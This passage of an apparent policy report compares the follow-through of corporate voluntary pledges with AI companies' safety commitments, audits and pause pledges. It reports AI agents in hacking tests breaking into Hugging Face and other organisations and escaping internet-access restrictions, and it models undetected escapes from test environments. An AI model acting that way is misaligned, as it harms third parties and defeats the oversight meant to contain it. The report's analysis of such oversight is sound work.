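| Soy moratorium to 2025 | Kept | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
| Methane leaks | Disputed | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Cage-free eggs | Mixed | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
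| Better Chicken Commitment | Unclear | Present | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| European car emissions | Missed | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Cocoa, 2001 | Missed | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Sugar in food | Missed | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Cigarette advertising | Abandoned | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Present | Present |
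| Chick-fil-A chicken | Met, then weakened | Present | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Abandoned | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Soy moratorium from 2026 | Abandoned | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Partial |

Methane scores as present on cost because companies can sell much of the gas they stop leaking.

No feature is fully present in all six kept pledges. A quantified target and third-party verification come closest, since every kept pledge had both at least in part. But all seven pledges that firms missed, weakened or abandoned also had at least a partial target, and six of the seven had at least partial verification. These features accompany success partly because nobody can confirm that a firm has kept a vague promise that no outsider checks. Such a promise would probably never be listed as kept,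 even if the firm did everything it intended.

Low compliance cost best distinguishes the six kept pledges from the other seven. It was at least partly present in five of the kept pledges and only one of the others. The two exceptions have plausible explanations. The PFOA companies kept an expensive pledge while facing lawsuits and an EPA case about the same chemical. The cigarette companies abandoned a fairly cheap one after Congress had removed the threat behind it.

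The regulatory backstop predicts whether pledges are kept much less well than the economic models suggest. It was at least partly present in five of the six kept pledges and five of the seven others. One reason is that the scores record the threat on the day of the pledge, while firms decide later whether to comply. The threats behind the cigarette code and the cocoa protocol weakened soon after the industries signed, while the threat behind the milk drinks target stayed in place.

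Several pairs of pledges differ on only one feature in the table.

| Pair | Feature that differs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Soy moratorium before and after the tax laws | Low compliance cost | Kept; abandoned |
| McDonald's and Chick-fil-A chicken | Low compliance cost | Kept; met, then weakened |
| PFOA and European car emissions | Quantified target | Kept; missed |
| Soy moratorium to 2025 and growth-promotion antibiotics | Market reward | Both kept |
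| Soy moratorium to 2025 and automatic braking | Third-party verification | Both kept |
| Chick-fil-A chicken and the banking alliance | Third-party verification | Weakened; abandoned |

The soy moratorium is the best comparison because the traders, the satellites and the rule stayed the same when participation became much more expensive on 1 January. The largest traders left that month. But the market reward for participating may also have been shrinking, because China has become by far the most important buyer of Brazilian soy and its importers may care less about deforestation than European supermarkets do. The chicken pledges also suggest that cost matters, although Chick-fil-A reached its goal and kept to the stricter standard for about five years.

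The PFOA companies met the vaguer target, which may have been easier to satisfy. But if the table scored their 2010 target instead, their pledge would match the European car pledge on all six features. Two pledges with identical scores can therefore end differently. The most obvious remaining differences, which have no columns in the table, are that each chemical company answered for its own emissions, while the carmakers shared an average, and that the chemical companies faced lawsuits.

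The British sugar programme offers another close comparison, between two products. Yogurt and packaged milk drinks both come from dairy companies and had the same percentage target and public monitor, but sugar fell more than twice as much in milk drinks. Of the two, only milk drinks could lose a tax exemption. This backstop is the most visible difference between them, though a drink's recipe may also be easier to change.

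The table also cannot show when a government opposes a pledge, as Texas and Mato Grosso did by penalizing firms that took part. In the condition for keeping a pledge, such penalties add to the cost, C, and can outweigh strong scores elsewhere in the table, as they did for soy. Such hostility is not the general trend in climate policy. In the latest round of a University of Oxford survey of 37 jurisdictions, policymakers had strengthened climate rules 82 times and weakened them 42 times, according to Trellis' *Voluntary climate action isn't so voluntary anymore*. But one hostile jurisdiction can cause a pledge to fail if enough of the pledge's members do business there.

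### How much weight the comparison can bear

The pledges are not independent, since the soy moratorium appears twice and the American chicken pledges came from competitors responding to the same campaign. Whoever scored the pledges also knew how they ended. Without these two problems, a pattern as strong as the one for compliance cost would arise by chance about one time in 40.

The scores also depend on judgements that hindsight can influence, and cost is the hardest feature to judge in advance. Guidance 213 is scored as partial for low cost because drugmakers could keep selling most of their products, but one could argue for absent, since their sales fell by a third. The banking alliance is scored as absent because full compliance would have meant turning away borrowers, but it could be called partial, since the banks seem to have changed their lending very little. With those two changes,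 low cost would be at least partly present in four of the six kept pledges and two of the seven others. A pattern that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

These pledges are on the list because they are well known, and pledges tend to become well known by succeeding early, failing badly or causing a political fight. Journalists and researchers are unlikely to cover a trade association's promise that its members quietly kept or forgot. Most of the cases are American or European, and more than half concern food or farming.

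Some features occur together so often that we cannot separate their effects by comparing these cases. Every pledge with full verification also had a fully quantified target, so the table contains no example of a strong auditor checking a vague promise. None of the kept pledges combined high compliance costs with the absence of a backstop, the combination least likely to survive according to the models. The Chick-fil-A and banking alliance pledges both had this combination, and the Better Chicken Commitment has it too.

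## How AI companies have kept their safety pledges so far

Developers of advanced AI began making public safety pledges in 2023, so only a few have come due. The pledges range from publishing a document, which takes some staff time, to halting work on a company's main product.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

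- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do
- research risks to society
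- apply AI to problems such as climate change

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies. Because the commitments don't define what counts as fulfilment, the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three covered red-teaming, for example: whether the company tested its models itself, whether it brought in outside testers, and whether the tests covered every danger listed in the commitment, such as biological weapons and self-replication. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

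Wang and colleagues give the average score as 52% in their abstract but 53.3% in their results section. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
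| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. The two figures for model weights differ only because Palantir scored zero in one version of the results and 100% in the other. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on model weights.

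All 16 companies described what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since such descriptions also help sell the product. Only five companies published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed dangers, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. These two findings largely overlap, because the early signatories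 were those six companies plus Inflection, which scored 37%. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether signing early or belonging to the association made any difference. The leading companies may score well simply because they build the kind of model that the commitments were written for. Several of the later signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to guard model weights barely applied to them.

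The scores also don't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. There was no earlier score to compare them with, and the researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn points for something it was already doing before it signed.

### How disclosure differs from conduct

A company can keep a promise without publishing the evidence. If two companies each do 20 of the 30 things on the list, but one documents all 20 and the other only 10, the first scores 67% and the second 33%. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that described in detail how it guards its model weights might help a thief. The low average for securing weights therefore reflects a mix of weak security and secrecy. Secrecy doesn't fully excuse the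 low scores, since at least one company documented each of the three security measures.

Scores based on disclosure can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, and gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

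A check by journalists after the first year illustrates the difference. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Wang and colleagues still gave Microsoft full marks for this commitment. Microsoft's programme may have improved in the months between the two assessments, or the indicators may have been too coarse to capture the exclusion.

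The quality of safety testing is even harder to judge from documents, because a published list of tests would look much the same whether the testers had a week or three months. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through the internal testing of its model GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

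### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A company can write a framework with little effort, but following it might mean giving up a product.

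METR, a non-profit that researches how to evaluate AI models, has tracked the frameworks. The table combines two of its lists: *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around the time of the deadline, and the later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Original signatories | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Framework published | Framework published |
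| xAI | Draft only | Framework published |
| IBM | Summary of its existing practices | No framework listed |
| Samsung | Framework for AI on its devices only | No framework listed |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Nothing | No framework listed |

Nine of the 16 companies had published a full framework by around the deadline, and ten had done so by the end of the year. xAI also missed its own deadline for finalizing its draft, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

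The pledge may have had little effect on the companies that moved first. Anthropic, for instance, published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Naver, G42 and Cohere are more likely to have written frameworks because they had promised to, although the dates cannot prove it.

The companies had also agreed on what a framework should contain, so publishing something called a framework was not enough to keep the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, which had published a framework, had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge. It gave no company a grade above B- and gave six an F.

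METR's December 2025 comparison of the frameworks supports the same conclusion. Of the ten original signatories with a framework, Naver and Cohere had set no capability thresholds, and Amazon and xAI had set thresholds but no conditions for halting a model's development. That leaves six of the original 16 signatories with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

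Even a framework with all these parts may be too vague to hold a company to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 frameworks with standard risk-management practice drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some of the gap is expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. More important for follow-through, they found the frameworks' wording so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. This vagueness lowers d, the chance of detection in the condition for keeping a pledge.

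### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Computing power is the main thing an AI company needs to train new models and serve customers, so this was an expensive promise.

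By May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received what it was promised, according to people familiar with its work. According to the news site Quartz, OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that train AI models. Tech Brew reported that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

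These accounts rely largely on unnamed insiders, and the wording of the promise is ambiguous. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips when it promises a team 20% of them over four years. It might owe the team 2,000 chips throughout the four years, or only the equivalent of 2,000 chips for one year, which is 500 chips for four years. If the company later owns 50,000 chips and gives the team 1% to 2% of them, the team gets 500 to 1,000. That satisfies the second reading but is at most half of what the first requires.

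OpenAI's figures are not public, so a calculation like this cannot show whether it was technically behind schedule. But a company that meant to keep the promise had little reason to refuse the team's requests, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year pledge. Although the pledge had a number, a baseline and a deadline, it had no outside check, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to journalists.

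### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the most demanding pledge of all. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

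Anthropic did keep a less demanding part of the policy, which it could follow without giving up a product. In May 2025 its evaluators found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices build biological weapons, and the company released it with the stricter safeguards the policy prescribed.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, without the commitment to pause. It gave three main reasons:

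- **Competitors.** If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", Anthropic argued in a passage quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The world could then be less safe than if the careful developer had kept going.
- **Governments.** The company had hoped for regulation that would bind everyone, but Firstpost quotes its complaint that policy now favoured competitiveness and growth.
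- **Science.** The industry had not reached the consensus about risks that Anthropic had expected.

An executive put the first reason more bluntly to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

A pause faces a severe free-riding problem, because a rival may cancel out its benefit by building the same dangerous model a few months later. Dawson and Segerson's hopeful result doesn't apply, since a pause directly affects competition and no tax would automatically follow if companies failed to pause.

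Critics reply that the promise was worth having only if the company kept it when competitors did not follow. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost" and thought they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release new systems even when it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so".

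By the standard used for the other pledges, Anthropic replaced its promise with a weaker one. It had always been able to revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also announced the change openly and gave its reasons, which is more than most companies whose climate targets disappeared did. But competition was already an obvious obstacle when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, and customers, recruits and politicians who took the promise at face value gave the company credit for restraint that it later decided it could not maintain.

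The change may also conflict with the pledge Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the pledge has no exception for competition. It does let companies change their approach if they explain why, so Anthropic can argue that it complied.

Version 3.0 put more weight on transparency. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external reviews of those reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, even though the company has promised less about how it will respond to them. Anthropic has since revised the policy three times, reaching version 3.3 on 26 May 2026. To check whether the company followed its policy, outsiders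 have to know which version applied at the time.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. It also noted that all four companies had once banned military uses of their AI but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans had required each company to turn away a large customer that wanted to buy its AI.

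### What the scorecards measure

Reviewers for the institute's index, the main scorecard of 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for "existential safety", meaning plans for keeping control of systems that could threaten humanity's survival, and no company got better than a C- in that category. Fortune (2025) reported that eight companies had received only Ds and Fs in the same category in the previous edition.

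These grades are useful for comparing companies' practices, but they don't measure whether companies kept their pledges. DeepSeek did not sign the White House or Seoul pledges, so it could get an F without breaking either one. A company could also keep a weak pledge perfectly and still get a D. The index is evidence of whether companies keep their pledges mainly where it records how they have changed their policies.

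Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That is a fair objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

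Meta was on the list of companies backing away from a pause, but it rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it had published a more detailed framework. The institute observed that five of the companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. So companies were improving their documents while withdrawing their most demanding promises.

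### The pauses of August and September 2026

A few months later, two of the companies that had weakened their pause pledges did pause some of their work. The first pauses followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to stay within a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training for two weeks, Fortune reported. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

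In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

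Delaying a major product costs a company money, so these decisions suggest that AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of sales. Whether they are also evidence that pledges work depends on why the companies made them.

Earlier pledges explain part of OpenAI's behaviour. Its framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level in hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. The pause was close to what the framework required, and is the best evidence that a written commitment affected a decision that held up a company's own work.

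The incidents explain most of the other pauses better than the pledges do. Both companies acted after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers or escaped their restrictions. If pledges were the main cause, restraint should have become rarer as the pledges weakened, but Anthropic paused some training six months after withdrawing its general promise to pause. An AI company also has selfish reasons to stop agents that attack third parties, since it could be sued, as the makers of PFOA were, and lose the trust of business customers.

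The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents that provoked it. Axios reported that in September, after the first pause had ended, a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so fear of regulators could have influenced even the first pause. Companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, too late to explain any of these decisions.

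The pauses were also much narrower than what Anthropic had once promised. Both companies stopped particular kinds of work, mostly for a few weeks, after something had already gone wrong. Anthropic had pledged to stop before a model became dangerous and to wait until safeguards were ready, however long that took. A company could make pauses like these and still be unwilling to keep that pledge, particularly if its competitors kept going.

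### Whether companies kept the cheap pledges more often

So far, AI companies have kept easy pledges more often than demanding ones. The table lists six pledges for which there is some evidence of whether companies kept them.

| Pledge | Main cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Very little, and it helps sales | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | 9 of 16 at around the deadline, 10 by December 2025 |
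| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Small payments and repairs | 8 of 16 showed that they had done at least part of it |
| Give 20% of computing power to alignment research | A fifth of a scarce resource | Missed, according to insiders |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delayed products and lost sales | Weakened or withdrawn by four companies |
| Refuse military work | Lost contracts | Reversed by four companies |

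The contrast between cheap and expensive pledges rests on only three expensive ones, all made by the same few companies. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges were also watching each other, so they count as fewer than four independent cases. If the six pledges were independent and three counted as kept, those three would all be the cheap ones by chance one time in 20. If the pledge to reward people for reporting flaws counted as broken, because half of the companies showed nothing, the two remaining kept pledges would both be cheap by chance one time in five.

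Cost also doesn't explain why some companies failed to keep cheap pledges. Mistral and Inflection could have afforded to write a framework, and eight companies showed no sign of a reward scheme that would have cost them little. A company may neglect a cheap promise because nobody it depends on will notice.

The cheap pledges were also mostly the ones outsiders could check, so companies may have kept them partly for that reason. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but only insiders knew how many chips OpenAI's alignment team received. Securing model weights had the lowest score of the eight White House commitments, but it is both expensive and hard to observe, so that result can't separate the two explanations either.

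The pause pledges are the exception, because keeping them would have required a large sacrifice and anyone could read them. Outsiders noticed the change to Anthropic's policy on the day it appeared. The company could withdraw the promise in public because no law required it to pause and it judged that being overtaken would do it more harm than the criticism.

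## Which of the six features current AI safety commitments have

Four sets of safety commitments now apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, each company's own safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The accord is the newest, and its first deadlines fall at the end of 2026.

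### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The agreement is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of controls:

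- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
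- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

How much of this is a promise depends on the wording. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, was written by someone who used to negotiate binding agreements for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. It points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that "will" applies only to the meetings. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has breached them. But the signatories also wrote that each company is "committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. A signatory that never hired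 an auditor would therefore have broken its word, though it is much harder to say when a signatory has done enough.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced the following dates (CNA, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended the meeting in xAI's place.

| Date | Step | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
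| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | An aim |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has announced a process by the end of the year. However, the announced steps include no date for a first audit report. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, begin the audit in the summer and still have met the deadline. Its board committee might then meet in January with no outside findings to review. The January meeting is also only an aim, so the company would not break a promise if the committee met in March instead.

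The accord may also require little that is new. The blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, companies could keep the accord without changing anything. The post's claim is probably too sweeping. Some outside evaluations are not the same as an auditor who regularly checks whether the controls work, and the recent break-ins suggest that the existing controls had gaps.

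### Evaluators, frameworks and the European code

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, ANI reported, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Amodei thought the most effective approach would be a law requiring transparency, third-party audits and embedded evaluators at every American frontier company, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The two companies pledged the part of that plan they could carry out without a law.

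An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and internal tests, while an ordinary auditor might see only the finished product or a set of documents. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during testing never noticed. Someone inside the AI company therefore has to detect such break-ins, because the victims may not notice them.

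The safety frameworks are older. Each company writes its own and can revise it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies that provide general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories promise to write a safety framework, assess each model's risks and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so the code contains a form of the pause pledge.

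### Thresholds or procedures

The accord sets out procedures but no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus, said it does not define key terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them.

Suppose an AI agent tries to leave its test environment in 2% of runs, and the company's monitoring catches nine attempts out of ten. One run in 500 then ends in an undetected escape. Under the accord, the company should monitor its models, check that the monitoring works and fix any "issues", but the text gives no way to decide whether one escape in 500 is an issue. One company could stop testing until it had improved the monitoring, another could treat the rate as normal, and both could claim to have kept the accord.

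The accord currently scores as partial on quantified target because it has dates but no number or baseline. It would have scored as absent on the day the companies signed. The minimum standards due in January could include a number, if the companies agree on one and publish it.

The frameworks come closer to setting real limits. A threshold such as "could help a novice build a biological weapon" sets a point at which the company must act, although testers can disagree about whether a model has reached it. The EU code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk in advance and explain which levels they consider acceptable. Since each company sets its own limits, two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. Both the frameworks and the code score as partial.

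The embedded-evaluator pledges lack a measurable target, because the reported promises include no number, baseline or date. A measurable version might promise to give five evaluators access to every large training run by a certain month. Without such a target, a company could admit one evaluator for a few weeks and say it had kept its promise.

### Who checks, and who sees the result

An outside audit is the accord's most promising feature, but the signatories left most of the details open. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the text sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or audit methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. The government does not choose or approve the auditors. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the companies share no common auditor or testing method.

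The December announcement made it clearer that the companies will select the auditor, since they agreed to "hire" one. They will presumably also pay the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's ordinary system, where audits were too lenient. AI companies and their auditors may care more about their reputations than those in Gujarat did, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. One might ask its auditor to confirm that it has a monitoring policy and keeps logs, while the other might give specialists two months to try to get agents past the controls. An auditor might also assess controls that it helped design. Desai recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and have their own work independently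 reviewed. Her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but her recommendations are consistent with the evidence from Gujarat, where checks on auditors were part of the successful reform.

Auditing an AI developer also takes an unusual mix of skills. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's controls and weigh its evidence. A team with only one kind of expertise could miss a serious problem.

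Embedded evaluators would have better access, but those who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share the engineers' view of what is safe and become less critical, like the returning auditors in the supply-chain study by Short and colleagues. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the posts permanent but rotating the evaluators, and by letting an outside body choose them.

The EU code requires companies to use independent evaluators as well as their own testers, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched and cannot find anyone qualified. Companies choose the evaluators, but the reports go to a regulator and the AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations, so a lenient evaluator is more likely to be caught. The public may see only summaries of the reports.

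Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that those concerns went unheeded. The accord's board committee is meant to let such warnings bypass executives who want to release the model. But National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If the committee discussed the finding and still allowed the release, it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the accord.

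All four commitments have partial third-party verification, and the EU code's is the strongest. None guarantees that an outsider will check every company's results and publish the findings.

### The cost of an audit and the cost of a delay

Audits cost a large AI company far less than holding back a product. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10% to that. Each month of delay would cost it about $167 million in sales. An audit team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about as much as the company would lose by releasing the model two days late. The company could also lose customers to a competitor during a delay.

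The accord therefore combines a promise that is cheap to keep with one that could be expensive. Hiring an auditor costs little, so the signatories will probably do it. Fixing what the auditor finds might take months of work on a model that is otherwise ready to sell. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the fixes are made, but there is no deadline and the company can release the model in the meantime, so the accord as worded scores as partial on low compliance cost.

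The evaluator pledges get the same score because outsiders need staff time, computing power and access to valuable secrets, but the reported promises do not let them block a release. The frameworks and the EU code score as lacking this feature because following them in full can mean delaying or abandoning a model.

This difference makes the accord easier to keep but limits what it can achieve. Homeland Security News Wire similarly criticizes the accord for not changing the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing more powerful systems.

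### Customers, investors and insurers

There is little evidence that anyone in the market rewards AI companies for keeping safety commitments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each developer's technology will work as intended. That could help sales, but any benefit would begin when a company signs. If the audits stay private, customers cannot tell which companies kept their commitments.

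Business customers are the most likely source of a real reward. Desai argues that executives who buy AI systems need to know who assessed the systems, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. Regulators may push some of these customers to ask for this information. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Such a bank might prefer a supplier with a credible audit, although the ECB's request was about defending against attackers, whichever models they use.

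Investors have a reason to care because accidents can be expensive. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball. A company that prevents such accidents should be worth more, which gives it a reason to be safe whether or not it has made a pledge. Investors reward a company for keeping a pledge only if they can see that the pledge lowers the risk and price the shares accordingly.

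Insurers could offer a more direct reward by charging less for audited systems. The accounting body AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, have announced a joint service that combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. They evidently expect customers for AI audits, but the announcement isn't evidence that insurers reward developers for complying with the accord, which covers much more than the agents a business might buy.

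The frameworks score as partial on market reward because publishing them earned companies such as Anthropic some credit with customers and recruits. The other three commitments score as absent for now. The audits under the accord have barely begun, so its score could change if companies publish the results and large customers start asking for them.

### Developers that have not signed

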